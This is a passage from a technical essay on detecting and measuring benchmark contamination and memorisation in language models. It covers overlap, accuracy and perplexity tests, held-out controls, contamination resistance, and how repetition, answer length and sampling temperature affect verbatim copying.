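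The clean model may have already seen some of the data. Ji and colleagues announced in March 2023, before Alibaba released its first Qwen models, that they would release their training and evaluation data, so Qwen-7B-Chat may have trained on some of it. That would make the clean score too high and the rise too small. This possibility makes 17.57% less reliable as a baseline, but it doesn't undermine the finding that fine-tuning increased the overlap.

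The experiment used one model, one dataset and one way of contaminating the model. A larger model, more passes through the data or full fine-tuning might give a different result on the new questions. The experiment is at best an example of AdEval's questions resisting one kind of contamination, as measured by wording.

### The accuracy and perplexity tests

Accuracy is a more direct way to find out whether knowing the old questions helps with the new ones. In the earlier version of the paper, Yang gave six models, among them GPT-4o mini and Claude 3.5 Haiku, multiple-choice questions from AdEval, Auto-Dataset and LatestEval. Each model answered them once on their own and once with the corresponding old questions added to the prompt. The table gives the change in accuracy, in percentage points:

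| Model | AdEval | Auto-Dataset | LatestEval |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| GPT-3.5 Turbo | −1.1 | +4.6 | +4.1 |
| GPT-4o mini | −0.4 | +1.9 | +4.1 |
| Doubao-pro-32k | +0.6 | +2.4 | +5.7 |
| Qwen-plus | +0.5 | +5.6 | +6.1 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku | +2.9 | +0.8 | +3.9 |
| GLM-4-Flash | +5.3 | +3.8 | +8.0 |
| Average | +1.3 | +3.2 | +5.3 |

These changes are the differences between the accuracies that Yang reports. Two of the differences printed in the paper are wrong: 0.2 should be 0.6 for Doubao-pro-32k on AdEval, and 9.6 should be 6.1 for Qwen-plus on LatestEval.

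On average, the old questions helped the models least on AdEval's questions, which agrees with the overlap test. The gain was smaller on AdEval than on LatestEval for all six models, but for Claude 3.5 Haiku and GLM-4-Flash it was smaller still on Auto-Dataset. GLM-4-Flash's results are also noisy, because it refused to answer about 5% of the questions.

Putting an old question in the prompt only approximates contamination, because the model can read the exact text, whereas a contaminated model has to recall what it learned in training. This method can therefore overestimate how much a half-remembered item would help a model. It can also underestimate the effect of training, which can teach a model the answers to many related questions at once.

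Errors in the new questions could also hide a gain, because a correct answer gets no credit when the answer key is wrong. Yang had three language models vote on the answers and found an error rate of 5.8% for AdEval's questions based on MMLU, against 9.0% for Auto-Dataset and 7.5% for LatestEval. These three models were also among the six in the accuracy test. They may have missed some errors. One sample question that Yang gives the generator as a guide asks which regular expression (a formula that describes a set of strings) matches the same strings as another, and at least two of its four options are correct.

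Yang also reports perplexity, a measure of how predictable a model finds a text. For a text of N tokens,

perplexity = exp(−(1/N) × sum of log p(i)),

where p(i) is the probability that the model gives to token i after reading the tokens before it. A perplexity of 1 means that the model was certain of every token. At 10, it was as uncertain on average as if it had been choosing among ten equally likely tokens each time.

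Like other tests based on probabilities, perplexity can detect contamination that leaves the wording of the answers unchanged. But comparing the perplexity of old and new questions is risky, because a language model wrote the new ones, and model-written text tends to be predictable anyway. Comparing the same text before and after contamination is safer. Even then, perplexity shows only whether the text has become more familiar to the model, not whether the model can use it to answer a different question.

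### A stricter test of resistance

The overlap and accuracy tests both rely on averages, which can hide changes that cancel out. If one answer's overlap rises from 10% to 30% and another's falls from 30% to 10%, the average stays at 20%, even though contamination affected both answers.

*The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) avoids this by comparing results question by question. It defines contamination resistance as the share of updated questions on which the model's result, right or wrong, is the same before and after training on the original benchmark. Suppose a model gets only questions 1 and 2 right on a five-question test before contamination, and only questions 4 and 5 right afterwards. Its accuracy is 40% both times, but its result is the same only on question 3, so its resistance is 20%.

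They also checked that the models were clean before contaminating them. Of 14 candidates, they kept the 10 that passed three contamination tests on all five benchmarks. They then fine-tuned each model in two ways. The mild version mixed the benchmark with 20,000 other training examples and went through the data once, while the intensive version used only the benchmark and went through it three times.

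Sun and colleagues tried 20 ways of updating a benchmark, from swapping in synonyms to writing new questions. None was significantly more resistant to contamination than the unchanged benchmark across all five benchmarks. AdEval wasn't one of the 20, so this doesn't refute Yang's result. But some of the 20 write new questions for different levels of Bloom's taxonomy, which is close to what AdEval does, so there is reason to doubt that AdEval would do well in the same test.

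Sun and colleagues also measure fidelity, the share of questions on which the clean model gets the same result on the original and updated versions. They need this second measure because an unrelated benchmark would also have high resistance. They give the example of replacing a set of school mathematics problems with history questions. Training on the mathematics problems wouldn't help with the history, but the new benchmark would no longer test mathematics.

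AdEval may well have low fidelity, because under its instructions a new question should have a different focus and preferably be harder. A clean model that answers the original planet question correctly could fail the version with angular momentum. Yang could have measured both properties on the BELLE data by having the clean model answer both sets of questions and the contaminated model answer the new ones, then grading each answer as right or wrong.

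## Separating memorised answers from learned style and subject matter

A contaminated model's answers can move closer to the reference answers even if the model hasn't memorised any of them. Fine-tuning on a benchmark also teaches the model the typical length, layout, vocabulary and subject matter of the benchmark's answers, all of which can raise LCS similarity, even on items the model never saw. To find out how much of a rise is due to memorisation, the tester has to keep some items out of the contaminating data and see how much their scores rise too.

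### What fine-tuning teaches besides the answers

The reference solutions in GSM8K, a set of grade-school mathematics problems, repeat each calculation inside double angle brackets and give the final number after four hash signs. A model trained on a few hundred of these solutions will probably lay out its answer to a new problem in the same way. The repeated numbers then lengthen the LCS, even if the tester strips out the punctuation. Shorter answers can also raise the score if they are closer to the reference solution's length, because a difference in length limits how high the score can go.

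Zawalski, Boubdir and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning*, found this kind of spillover in a test based on probabilities. They put another item from the same dataset before each test item and check whether the model becomes more or less confident about the test item's text. The added item usually raises confidence on an unfamiliar dataset and often lowers it on a familiar one. The contamination score is the share of test items for which confidence falls. After they fine-tuned a small model on MMLU questions, MMLU questions it had never seen also scored as highly contaminated. Scores rose slightly on other question-answering benchmarks but not on unrelated books.

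The spillover isn't always this large. Alibaba deliberately trained its Qwen 2.5 models on GSM8K's training set, excluding questions that overlapped heavily with the test set. Zawalski and colleagues report a score of 100% on the training set but only 27% on the test set, although both have the same style. One possible reason is that GSM8K was a tiny part of Qwen's training data, whereas a model fine-tuned on a single benchmark has little else to learn from. Because the spillover varies, testers have to measure the effect of style in each experiment rather than assume a standard correction.

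### Splitting the benchmark in half

The basic experiment has four steps:

1. Split the benchmark's items into two halves at random.
2. Fine-tune a copy of the clean model on the questions and reference answers in one half (the seen items). The other half are the held-out items.
3. Have the clean and contaminated models answer every item, with the same prompts and greedy decoding.
4. Score each answer against its reference, and average the scores for each model and each half.

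The estimate of memorisation is the rise on the seen items minus the rise on the held-out items. Here it is with invented numbers:

| Items | Clean model | Contaminated model | Rise |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Seen | 0.18 | 0.42 | 0.24 |
| Held-out | 0.18 | 0.30 | 0.12 |
| Difference |  |  | 0.12 |

Half of the rise on the seen items also occurs on items that the model never trained on, so memorising the seen items can't explain that half. The other half, 0.12, is specific to the seen items. Yang's 24.6-point rise on the BELLE questions has no held-out result to compare it with, so it could be mostly memorisation or mostly style.

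Economists call this calculation difference-in-differences. Lesci, Meister and colleagues (2024), in *Causal Estimation of Memorisation Profiles*, apply it to language models, mainly using the probabilities a model gives to texts. They define memorisation as the difference between how well a model predicts a text after training on it and how well the same model would have predicted it without that training. Nobody can observe the second quantity, so the held-out items are used to estimate it.

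This estimate requires two assumptions. The first, "parallel trends", is that without training on the seen items, the model's scores on them would have changed by the same average amount as its scores on the held-out items. Splitting the items at random makes this true on average, but it could easily be false if the tester contaminated the model with the first half of a benchmark sorted by subject. The second is that memorising seen items does not help the model answer held-out ones. This can be false even with a random split if items are related, for example when several questions concern the same passage. The model may then answer a held-out question from memory of a seen one, which makes the estimate too low. Putting each group of related items entirely in one half avoids this.

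The second assumption, "no anticipation", is that training has no effect before it happens. Here that means the clean model has not already seen the benchmark. If it saw the whole benchmark during pretraining, the experiment measures only the effect of seeing half of it again.

A simpler estimate compares the two halves using only the contaminated model. In the example this also gives 0.42 − 0.30 = 0.12, because the clean model scored 0.18 on both halves. With few items, though, chance can make one half easier. If the clean scores had been 0.20 and 0.16, the simpler estimate would include a 0.04 difference that existed before contamination.

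Lesci and colleagues show that subtracting the earlier scores makes the estimate more precise under mild conditions. If the items' scores have the same variance before and after contamination, the correlation between the two sets of scores must be above 0.5. Fine-tuning that rewrites most of the answers could push the correlation below 0.5, and the simpler estimate would then be more precise.

The rise on held-out items can include a real improvement at the task, or skills that help only on this benchmark. Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026), in *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*, found that training on half of one reasoning benchmark raised accuracy just as much on the other half. Contamination can therefore raise the benchmark score even when the estimate is near zero.

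### How precise the estimate is

A paired bootstrap shows how much the estimate depends on which items happen to be in the benchmark. The tester computes each item's change, which is its contaminated score minus its clean score. If there are 200 seen items, a program draws 200 of their changes at random with replacement, so some items appear more than once and others not at all. It does the same for the held-out items, subtracts one average from the other, and repeats this perhaps 10,000 times. The middle 95% of the results is the confidence interval.

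The bootstrap is "paired" because it keeps each item's clean and contaminated scores together. Resampling them separately would add the differences between easy and hard items to the uncertainty, which usually makes the interval too wide.

Suppose the changes in the invented example have a standard deviation of 0.25. With 200 items in each half, the interval around 0.12 runs from about 0.07 to 0.17. With 30 per half, it runs from about −0.01 to 0.25, so the tester can't rule out that style caused the whole rise.

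This interval treats the two models as fixed, so it leaves out variation between training runs. Each run uses a random order of examples and random starting values for some LoRA weights, and either can affect which items the model memorises. The remedy is to repeat the fine-tuning with several random seeds and report how much the estimate varies.

Changing the split for each training run is better still. *Counterfactual Memorization in Neural Language Models* (2021) describes training many models on random subsets of the data. For each example, the score is the average performance of the models that trained on it minus the average performance of those that didn't, so each item serves as its own control. The version that needs the least training uses two models and swaps the halves between them, as Singh did with the adapters in LeakScale.

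As Lesci and colleagues point out, averaging over runs measures what a type of model tends to memorise rather than what one particular model has memorised. That tendency is usually what matters for testing a benchmark, but an auditor who suspects a particular model needs to know what that model has memorised.

### A control trained on similar data

Held-out items don't distinguish the benchmark's own style from the general effects of fine-tuning. For that, the tester can fine-tune another copy of the clean model on similar questions and answers from elsewhere, with about the same number of examples and the same settings. Continuing the invented example:

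| Model | Seen items | Held-out items |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Clean | 0.18 | 0.18 |
| Fine-tuned on similar data from elsewhere | 0.26 | 0.26 |
| Contaminated | 0.42 | 0.30 |

Of the total rise of 0.24, 0.08 comes from training on any data of this kind, 0.04 from features the benchmark's items share, and 0.12 from the specific items the model saw. In practice, these effects may not simply add up, because memorising a phrase doesn't raise the score further if the model's new style would have led it to write that phrase anyway. The 0.12 therefore doesn't measure how much text the model has memorised.

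*Zero Gap Is Not Restoration* (Hou, Jiao and colleagues, 2026) builds a control like this into its clean model. To make the clean model, the researchers fine-tuned each base model on 660 problems from GSM8K's training set, mixed with 1,840 general examples. They then trained it further on 660 of the 1,319 test problems, mixed with the same general examples, to make the contaminated model. Because the clean model had already learned the format, the format explains little of any difference between the two. The contaminated model had trained for longer, but the 659 test problems left out of its training can show whether that mattered.

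### Gains from other items of the same kind

An older experiment suggests that style and subject can account for most of the rise in overlap. In *A Taxonomy for Data Contamination in Large Language Models*, Palavalli, Bertsch and Gormley (2024) trained GPT-2 Large, a small model from 2019, to summarise texts from three datasets: news articles from CNN and the Daily Mail, chat conversations (SAMSum), and news articles with very short summaries (XSum). They divided each dataset equally into a training part, a test part and an extra part, which they call "in-domain".

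Some models went through additional pretraining on the test part or the extra part, mixed with 10,000 samples of general web text, before fine-tuning on the training part. Others went straight to fine-tuning, on either the training part or the test part. All the models answered at temperature 0. The table gives ROUGE-L against the reference summaries, on a scale from 0 to 100, averaged over three runs for each kind of training:

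| Training | CNN/Daily Mail | SAMSum | XSum |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| None beyond the original GPT-2 | 13.63 | 8.38 | 9.04 |
| Fine-tuning on the training part | 18.15 | 25.83 | 19.80 |
| Pretraining on the extra part, then fine-tuning on the training part | 18.93 | 26.39 | 19.99 |
| Pretraining on the test part, then fine-tuning on the training part | 19.50 | 26.98 | 20.08 |
| Fine-tuning on the test part | 20.52 | 28.41 | 22.97 |

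The cleanest comparison is between fine-tuning on the training part and fine-tuning on the test part, because the two parts are the same size and kind. On SAMSum, fine-tuning on the test part raised ROUGE-L by 20.0 points over the original model, and fine-tuning on the training part raised it by 17.5, so 87% of the gain didn't require seeing the test items. The corresponding figures are 77% for XSum and 66% for CNN/Daily Mail.

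When the test items appeared only in the additional pretraining, the models that saw them scored only 0.1 to 0.6 points higher than the models that saw the extra part. The standard deviations between runs were 0.25 to 0.40, so three runs aren't enough to tell gaps this small from chance. Later fine-tuning taught all of these models how to write the summaries, and it may also have overwritten some of what they had memorised.

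Pretraining on the test summaries without the articles or conversations they summarised didn't improve ROUGE-L. Compared with models that had no additional pretraining, scores were slightly lower on two datasets and fell from 19.80 to 18.16 on XSum. The model had seen the exact summaries but probably hadn't learned which document each one belonged to.

Palavalli and colleagues got less uniform results for question answering, which they scored by the percentage of answers that exactly matched the reference. On SQuAD, a set of questions about Wikipedia passages, the model scored 53.4% after pretraining on the test items and 52.4% after pretraining on other items. On the Children's Book Test, which has multiple-choice questions about stories, the scores were 52.1% and 44.2%. This 7.9-point gap is far larger than the standard deviations of about 0.9, so seeing the test items did raise the score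 on that test.

Even this result depends on the control. When the researchers removed the wrong options from the other Children's Book Test items before pretraining on them, the model reached 50.0% without seeing any test items. Presenting clean data differently could thus match most of the apparent effect of contamination. A tester with only the first control would have attributed about 8 points to the test items instead of about 2.

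These experiments probably understate memorisation in current models. Palavalli and colleagues used one small model and contaminated it only near the end of training, and they note that larger models memorise more. The percentages are more useful as a warning about how large the style effect can be than as a correction for other models.

### Checking that a model is contaminated

In their study of revised benchmarks, Sun and colleagues instead contaminated each model with a whole benchmark. This left no held-out items, so they used other checks to find out whether the contamination had worked. They fine-tuned all of the model's weights rather than just a LoRA correction. Both the mild and the intensive version showed the model each item three times, because the mild version's training mixture held three copies of the benchmark. The two versions therefore differed in how diluted the benchmark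 was.

The first check was accuracy inflation, the rise in accuracy on the original benchmark. It varied widely. Intensive contamination with RepliQA, a set of questions about fictional people and events, raised accuracy by 92.9 percentage points for Yi-1.5-34B but only 1.9 for Falcon3-10B. Mild contamination with ARC-Challenge raised Qwen2.5-14B's accuracy on that benchmark by 0.9 points.

The second check was retained correctness, the share of originally correct answers that stayed correct. It was above 90% in most cases but fell as low as 37.5% on RepliQA, probably because the clean models had answered so few of those questions correctly that a few changed answers had a large effect.

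For the third check, they measured perplexity on 5,000 examples from Alpaca, a general set of instructions and responses, to make sure that fine-tuning hadn't damaged the model. They describe perplexity as largely unchanged, but it changed considerably in some cases. It rose from 9.23 to 15.06 for Llama-3.1-8B after intensive contamination with RepliQA. It fell from 7.37 to 4.96 for Falcon3-10B after intensive contamination with MMLU, so training on exam questions had made quite different text more predictable. This drop looks more like a general effect of fine-tuning than a result of memorising benchmark answers.

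None of these checks separates memorisation from learned format. A model can retain its correct answers, keep its general abilities and gain accuracy just by learning the benchmark's answer format. RepliQA provides the best evidence of memorisation, since learning a format doesn't reveal facts about fictional people. For the other benchmarks, contaminating the model with a random half of the questions would have distinguished memorisation from format learning with little extra work.

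### What the revised benchmarks achieved

Sun and colleagues found a trade-off between contamination resistance (same results before and after contamination) and fidelity (same results on the original and updated versions). These are some of their results for MMLU under intensive contamination, averaged over ten models:

| Version of MMLU | Fidelity | Resistance |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Unchanged | 1.000 | 0.852 |
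| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.859 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.855 |
| MPA (six kinds of rewording and changes to the options) | 0.686 | 0.889 |
| New questions testing recall and understanding | 0.655 | 0.965 |

Small edits kept fidelity high but barely affected resistance to contamination. The new questions were far more resistant, but the clean models got a different result on about a third of them than on the originals.

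The four methods that write new questions did better than the study's overall conclusion suggests. Sun and colleagues could test them only on MMLU and ARC-Challenge, but all four were significantly more resistant to contamination than the original benchmark in both cases. AdEval works in much the same way, so the claim that it resists contamination is plausible, whatever the state of Yang's data.

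Translating the questions had almost no effect on MMLU, but on RepliQA, translation into Chinese raised resistance under intensive contamination from 0.597 to 0.959. The models had apparently memorised RepliQA's fictional facts in a form they could use only in English. On MMLU, some of the changed results may have come from a general shift in how the models chose options, which would carry over to another language.

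Resistance also needs a baseline, because fine-tuning on anything will change some results. If training on similar data from outside the benchmark also left only 85% of the MMLU results unchanged, a resistance of 0.852 would not indicate contamination. Sun and colleagues don't include this control.

### What an average hides

Rises and falls can cancel out in an average, as in the five-question test described earlier. To see by how much, let U be the sum of all the increases divided by the number of items, and D the sum of all the decreases divided by the same number. Then:

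average change = U − D

average size of change = U + D

The first can be zero when every item has changed. The second is zero only if none has.

Hou and colleagues found a case of this while testing LNE-blocking, a method that tries to undo contamination by suppressing memorised answers as the model writes. They estimated each model's chance of solving each GSM8K problem from 50 sampled answers, then compared a treated contaminated Llama-2 with the clean version. The treated model was still more likely than the clean model to solve some problems (U = 0.104) and less likely to solve others (D = 0.084). The average absolute difference was 0.188, but the positive and negative differences mostly cancelled, leaving an average difference of only 0.021 that makes the repair look almost perfect.

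Item-by-item comparisons are more vulnerable to noise, because random changes no longer cancel out. Hou and colleagues twice sampled one answer per problem from the clean model, and on 19% of the problems one answer was right and the other wrong. By Sun and colleagues' measure, the model's resistance to contamination would be only 0.81, even though it had not been contaminated. With 50 answers per problem each time, the average difference in the estimated chance of success fell to 0.041. Greedy decoding removes sampling noise, but not the variation between training runs.

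The average size of change can mislead if most items start with low scores. The clean Llama-2 solved only 21.9% of its attempts on average, so a contaminated model that failed every problem would differ from it by 0.219, whereas the untreated contaminated model differed by 0.379. By this measure, a model that can't solve anything looks closer to the clean model than the untreated one does. Hou and colleagues therefore group the problems by the clean model's chance of solving them, average within each group, and then average the groups. A tester could group items by clean overlap in the same way.

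For continuous scores, which would include LCS similarity, Sun and colleagues suggest measuring resistance by the correlation between items' scores before and after contamination. Correlation is a poor choice for overlap because it ignores a uniform increase. If contamination raised every item's overlap by 0.24, the correlation would be exactly 1 and the benchmark would seem perfectly resistant. Averaging the size of the change across items would correctly give 0.24.

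Individual scores can also show whether the model recited some of the reference answers or moved a little closer to all of them, which Yang's average of about 42% couldn't show.

The tester can use the held-out scores to set a threshold for telling these cases apart. If only 2 of 200 held-out answers score above 0.60, learned style rarely produces a score that high. About 2 of 200 seen answers should then exceed 0.60 without memorisation. If 40 seen answers do, the model has probably memorised most of those 40 items, although the scores alone can't show which few scored that high by chance.

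## How repetition, answer length and sampling change the overlap

The same contaminated model can have high overlap with the reference answers in one test and low overlap in another. The overlap depends on how often the model saw each answer in training, how long the answer is, and whether the tester uses greedy decoding or sampling.

### After the first wrong token

Suppose a model has memorised an answer well enough to give each correct token a probability of 0.99, as long as the text so far matches the reference. If the tester samples at a temperature of 1, the chance of an exact copy is 0.99 raised to the power of the number of tokens, which is 37% for a 100-token answer and 2% for a 400-token answer. Greedy decoding would copy both answers exactly, because it always picks the most likely token, which here is the one in the reference.

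An exact-match test gives an answer with one wrong token the same score as an answer about something else. The LCS gives partial credit, but how much depends on what the model writes after the wrong token. The table shows the average LCS similarity, counted in tokens, in two extreme cases:

| Answer length | Exact copies | LCS similarity if the model never returns to the reference | LCS similarity if it returns after each wrong token |
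| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 100 tokens | 37% | 0.63 | 0.99 |
| 400 tokens | 2% | 0.24 | 0.99 |

The "never returns" column counts only the text copied before the first wrong token, so chance matches would raise its scores somewhat. For the longer answer, the same memorisation could produce almost any score from 0.24 to 0.99.

Hayes, Swanberg and colleagues (2024), in *Measuring memorization in language models via probabilistic extraction*, give an example between these extremes. They prompted Pythia 12B, an open model, with 50 tokens of a training text and compared its output with the next 50. Greedy decoding copied the first 36 tokens, then diverged because the correct 37th token was only the second most likely. The full output was still only 8 edits (16%) away from the original, so its LCS similarity was at least 0.84. With sampling, the model had a 16.2% chance of producing all 50 tokens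 exactly.

Near-copies can account for much of what a model has memorised. In *Estimating near-verbatim extraction risk in language models with decoding-constrained beam search*, Cooper, Lemley and colleagues (2026) found that Llama 1 13B had a 14.3% chance of continuing a passage from *The Great Gatsby* exactly. Including the chance of producing either of two near-copies raised this to 35.8%. For some other passages, the chance of an exact copy was zero but the chance of a near-copy was over 85%.

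Exact matching and overlap can give opposite rankings of how much two models have memorised. In *Memorization Dynamics of Fill-in-the-Middle Pretraining*, von Arx and Dieudonné (2026) trained one model in the usual way and another to fill in the middle of a passage given its beginning and end. They counted the 32-token passages that each model had at least a 0.1% chance of reproducing exactly. The ordinary model had 3,279 and the other had 2,230, yet the ordinary model's average ROUGE-L was slightly lower (0.190 against 0.198). A single token with a probability of 0.0005 is enough to make a passage fail the exact criterion, even if the model is certain of the other 31.

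### How many copies it takes

Xu, Solergibert i Llaquet and colleagues (2025), in *Positional Fragility in LLMs*, measured how overlap grows with repetition, using book passages instead of a benchmark. They trained models on 83 billion tokens of text in which selected passages appeared between 1 and 128 times. They then prompted each model with the first 500 tokens of a passage and generated the next 500 by greedy decoding. These are their results for models with 1 billion and 8 billion weights:

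| Copies in training | ROUGE-L, 1 billion | ROUGE-L, 8 billion | Perplexity of the true text, 8 billion |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | 0.181 | 0.185 | 16.1 |
| 8 | 0.183 | 0.191 | 3.4 |
| 16 | 0.183 | 0.372 | 1.2 |
| 32 | 0.250 | 0.710 | 1.05 |
| 64 | 0.522 | 0.888 | 1.02 |
| 128 | 0.744 | 0.965 | 1.01 |

Unrelated passages have a ROUGE-L of about 0.18, so the larger model's output showed almost no sign of the text after eight copies. But its perplexity had already fallen from 16.1 to 3.4, equivalent to a typical probability of about 0.29 for each correct token. This probability is still too low for the model to reproduce the memorised text for long.

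Schaeffer and colleagues found a similar delay with the MATH test set, although they measured correctness and loss (the logarithm of perplexity) rather than the LCS. With greedy decoding, their models of 34 to 344 million weights scored close to the clean baseline with up to 10 copies of the test set in the training data, and scores jumped to near the maximum at around 100 copies.

The loss fell after far fewer copies. For each number of copies, Schaeffer and colleagues fitted a curve to predict how low the loss on the test set could go with unlimited computing power. For clean training data the limit was 3.594, which corresponds to a typical probability of 2.7% per token. Almost every model trained on even one copy of the test set had a loss below that limit. With 316 copies the limit was 0.035, or about 97% per token. These limits are extrapolated from at most five small model sizes, but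 the drop after a single copy was measured directly.

The figure of 100 copies doesn't apply to other models, because the effect depends on the copies' share of the training data. One copy of the test set is about 1.4 million tokens, and each model was trained on 20 tokens per weight. A hundred copies therefore made up about 20% of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest model's. For a model trained on 15 trillion tokens, like Llama 3, they would make up about 0.001%.

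In *Hubble*, Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025) tested this dilution by inserting the same texts into training sets of 100 billion and 500 billion tokens. On nearly all their tasks, the same number of copies produced weaker memorisation in the larger set.

In Xu and colleagues' experiment, clear copying began after fewer copies in larger models: about 64 for the model with 1 billion weights, 32 for the one with 3 billion and 16 for the one with 8 billion. They suggest that a model with 70 billion weights might need only two or three, but that is a long extrapolation from three points. I wouldn't use any of these thresholds to judge a frontier model, which is much larger and trained on far more text.

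 Frontier developers may also train in ways that suppress copying.

Goldfish loss leaves a small share of tokens out of the training signal, so the model never learns the complete sequence. When Xu and colleagues left out 2% of tokens, ROUGE-L stayed below 0.4 in the 8-billion-weight model after 128 copies of a passage. Without Goldfish loss, most passages had scored above 0.95. *Apertus* (2025), a report on open models with 8 and 70 billion weights, describes a similar result, with ROUGE-L staying at about 0.18 however often a passage had appeared, up to 128 times.

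The position of the text in the training sequence also affects the overlap. Xu and colleagues repeated the experiment with the passages placed 4,000 tokens into each sequence, after unrelated text. ROUGE-L then stayed at about 0.18 even after 256 copies, although the larger model's perplexity fell to 3.5. A benchmark item that leaked in the middle of a long web page may therefore be harder to extract than one at the start of a document.

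### Training on other data

Schaeffer and colleagues also kept the number of copies fixed while training on up to 16 times as much text, adding new text from the same clean source. The extra text lowered the loss on the MATH test set for clean models but raised it for heavily contaminated ones by diluting the copies. It began to raise the loss at 32 copies for the model with 34 million weights and at only 1 copy for the model with 93 million.

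Fine-tuning on MATH's separate training problems had a similarly mixed effect. It lowered the loss on the test set for models that had seen fewer than 10 copies, made no difference at 10 copies and raised the loss above that. On test problems with changed numbers, fine-tuning lowered the loss in 14 of 17 conditions. The contaminated models apparently got better at new problems while forgetting the solutions they had memorised.

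How much a model remembers of a text also depends on when it sees the text during training. Wei and colleagues found that a model with 1 billion weights had forgotten texts that appeared only in the first quarter of training. It remembered texts from the last quarter better than texts spread throughout training.

Overlap probably follows the same pattern. Yang's AdEval test fine-tuned the model on the benchmark just before testing it, which should produce an unusually high overlap for the number of exposures. A commercial model that trained on the benchmark early in pretraining, and then on trillions of other tokens, could show far less overlap.

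### Temperature and answer length

In Schaeffer and colleagues' models, scores were stable up to a temperature of about 0.56 and then fell quickly. Raising the temperature from 0 to 1 roughly halved the already low scores of models with 10 copies or fewer. With 1,000 copies, it cut the score by a factor of up to 40, to about the level of a clean model.

Raising the sampling temperature reduced accuracy most on problems with long solutions. The researchers grouped the problems by the length of the reference solution, from 15 to 1,949 tokens. For the largest model with 316 copies, raising the temperature from 0 to 1 reduced accuracy by about 45% on solutions of up to 100 tokens and by almost 100% on solutions of around 400. At low temperatures, length made almost no difference to the accuracy of highly contaminated models. The paper is inconsistent about the shape of the decline. Its text describes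 an exponential fall at low contamination, but a figure caption describes one at high contamination and high temperature.

Overlap depends on top-p as well as temperature. Top-p is the threshold in nucleus sampling, a method many systems use that draws only from the most likely tokens whose probabilities add up to that threshold. Borec, Sadler and Schlangen (2024), in *The Unreasonable Ineffectiveness of Nucleus Sampling on Mitigating Text Memorization*, fine-tuned a model with 125 million weights on texts repeated up to 30 times. Raising top-p from 0.2 to 0.8 cut exact reproduction from 69% to 37% for texts with 20 copies, but only from 97% to 78% for texts with 25.

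The smaller drop at 25 copies makes sense. If the memorised token has a probability of 0.85 and top-p is 0.8, the nucleus contains only that token, so sampling always picks it, as greedy decoding would. Sampling from the full vocabulary at the same temperature would pick a different token 15% of the time. Two tests at "temperature 1" can therefore give very different results if only one uses nucleus sampling.

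### The survival formula

Schaeffer and colleagues derived a formula for the chance that a model reproduces a whole solution. It starts from the loss at token t, which is −log of the probability that the model gives to the reference's token t after reading all the earlier ones. In most of their models, the average loss followed this pattern:

loss at token t ≈ E + A × t^(−α)

Here E is the loss that remains no matter how much of the solution is already in the model's context. A is the size of the extra loss at the start, and α sets how quickly it shrinks as the context grows.

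The chance of reproducing T tokens is the product of their probabilities, which is the same as exp(−total loss). Approximating the total with an integral from 1 to T gives:

P(T) ≈ exp(−E × (T − 1) − (A / (1 − α)) × (T^(1−α) − 1))

The first term grows by E with every token. The second adds up the shrinking extra loss. (If α is exactly 1, the second term becomes −A × log T.) The formula has three regimes, illustrated here with invented values:

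| Regime | E | A | α | P(100) | P(400) | P(1,600) |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Exponentially fast decoherence | 0.01 | 0.1 | 2 | 34% | 1.7% | 0.00001% |
| Brittle memorisation | 0 | 0.1 | 0.5 | 17% | 2.2% | 0.04% |
| Deterministic lock-in | 0 | 0.1 | 2 | 90.6% | 90.5% | 90.5% |

When decoherence is exponentially fast, E is above zero and eventually dominates. With E at 0.01, each extra token multiplies the chance of survival by about 0.99, as in the example at the start of this section. The chance of surviving 400 tokens is therefore about a twentieth of the chance of surviving 100.

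In brittle memorisation, E is close to zero and α is at most 1. The loss per token keeps shrinking, but too slowly for the total to level off. In the example, the total loss is 0.2 × (√T − 1), which is 1.8 at 100 tokens, 3.8 at 400 and 7.8 at 1,600. The chance of an exact copy still approaches zero, but much more slowly than in the first regime.

In deterministic lock-in, E is close to zero and α is above 1, so the extra loss shrinks fast enough for the total to level off at A / (α − 1). In the example that limit is 0.1, so the integral estimate of the chance of an exact copy never falls below exp(−0.1), or 90.5%. Nearly all the risk is in the first few tokens, where the integral is least accurate. Adding up the losses token by token gives a minimum of about 85%.

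Schaeffer and colleagues account for temperature by replacing α with α/τ, where τ is the temperature. A model with an α of 0.8 is brittle at a temperature of 1, but at 0.5 its effective exponent is 1.6, which puts it in lock-in. If E is 0 and A stays at 0.1, the chance of reproducing a 400-token solution rises from 31% to 85%. The rule can't hold down to a temperature of zero, where it would predict perfect copying of even weakly memorised text, because greedy decoding always departs from the reference wherever another token is more likely.

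The formula also describes an average solution, which can be misleading. If half the solutions have a total loss of 0 and the other half have a total loss of 8, the average loss of 4 gives a 2% chance of survival, but the model would reproduce about 50% of the solutions.

In the most contaminated of the largest models, the loss rises again towards the end of long solutions. Only 100 of the 5,000 solutions reach token 800, and those were harder to memorise throughout. The smallest clean model also breaks the pattern. Its loss rises along the solution, probably because it can't use much of the preceding text.

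### Designing the overlap test

We can only infer how these results carry over to LCS similarity. An exact copy has a similarity of 1, so the average similarity is at least P(T), provided that the model stops where the reference does. The average should usually fall more slowly than P(T) as temperature or length increases, because the LCS still includes the text before a wrong token and any matching text after it. It may also fall more slowly than accuracy, because a solution with one wrong digit can fail the problem and still have a similarity of 0.99.

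The tester should use the same temperature and top-p for the clean and contaminated models, and report both settings. Greedy decoding is the best starting point, but it isn't perfectly repeatable in practice. Xu and colleagues point out that changing the batch size, the number of prompts processed together, can cause small numerical differences that alter the output, so the batch size should also be the same for both models.

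Sampling several answers per question can reveal memorised text that greedy decoding misses. If each sample has a chance p of being a copy, the chance of at least one copy in n samples is 1 − (1 − p)^n. For the Pythia passage with p = 0.162, ten samples give an 83% chance. If p is only 0.01, it takes about 300 samples to reach 95%. On 10,000 emails from its training data, Pythia 2.8B reproduced 1.3% with greedy decoding, while Hayes and colleagues estimated that enough sampling could extract up to 9.04%.

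Taking the best of many samples also raises the overlap that occurs by chance, so the tester has to do the same for the clean model and the held-out items. Chance is a minor problem for exact copies of 50 tokens, since Hayes and colleagues found that even a huge number of samples rarely reproduced emails the model hadn't seen. LCS similarity is much easier to raise by chance. Reporting the average over samples as well as the maximum would show whether a high score was typical or rare.

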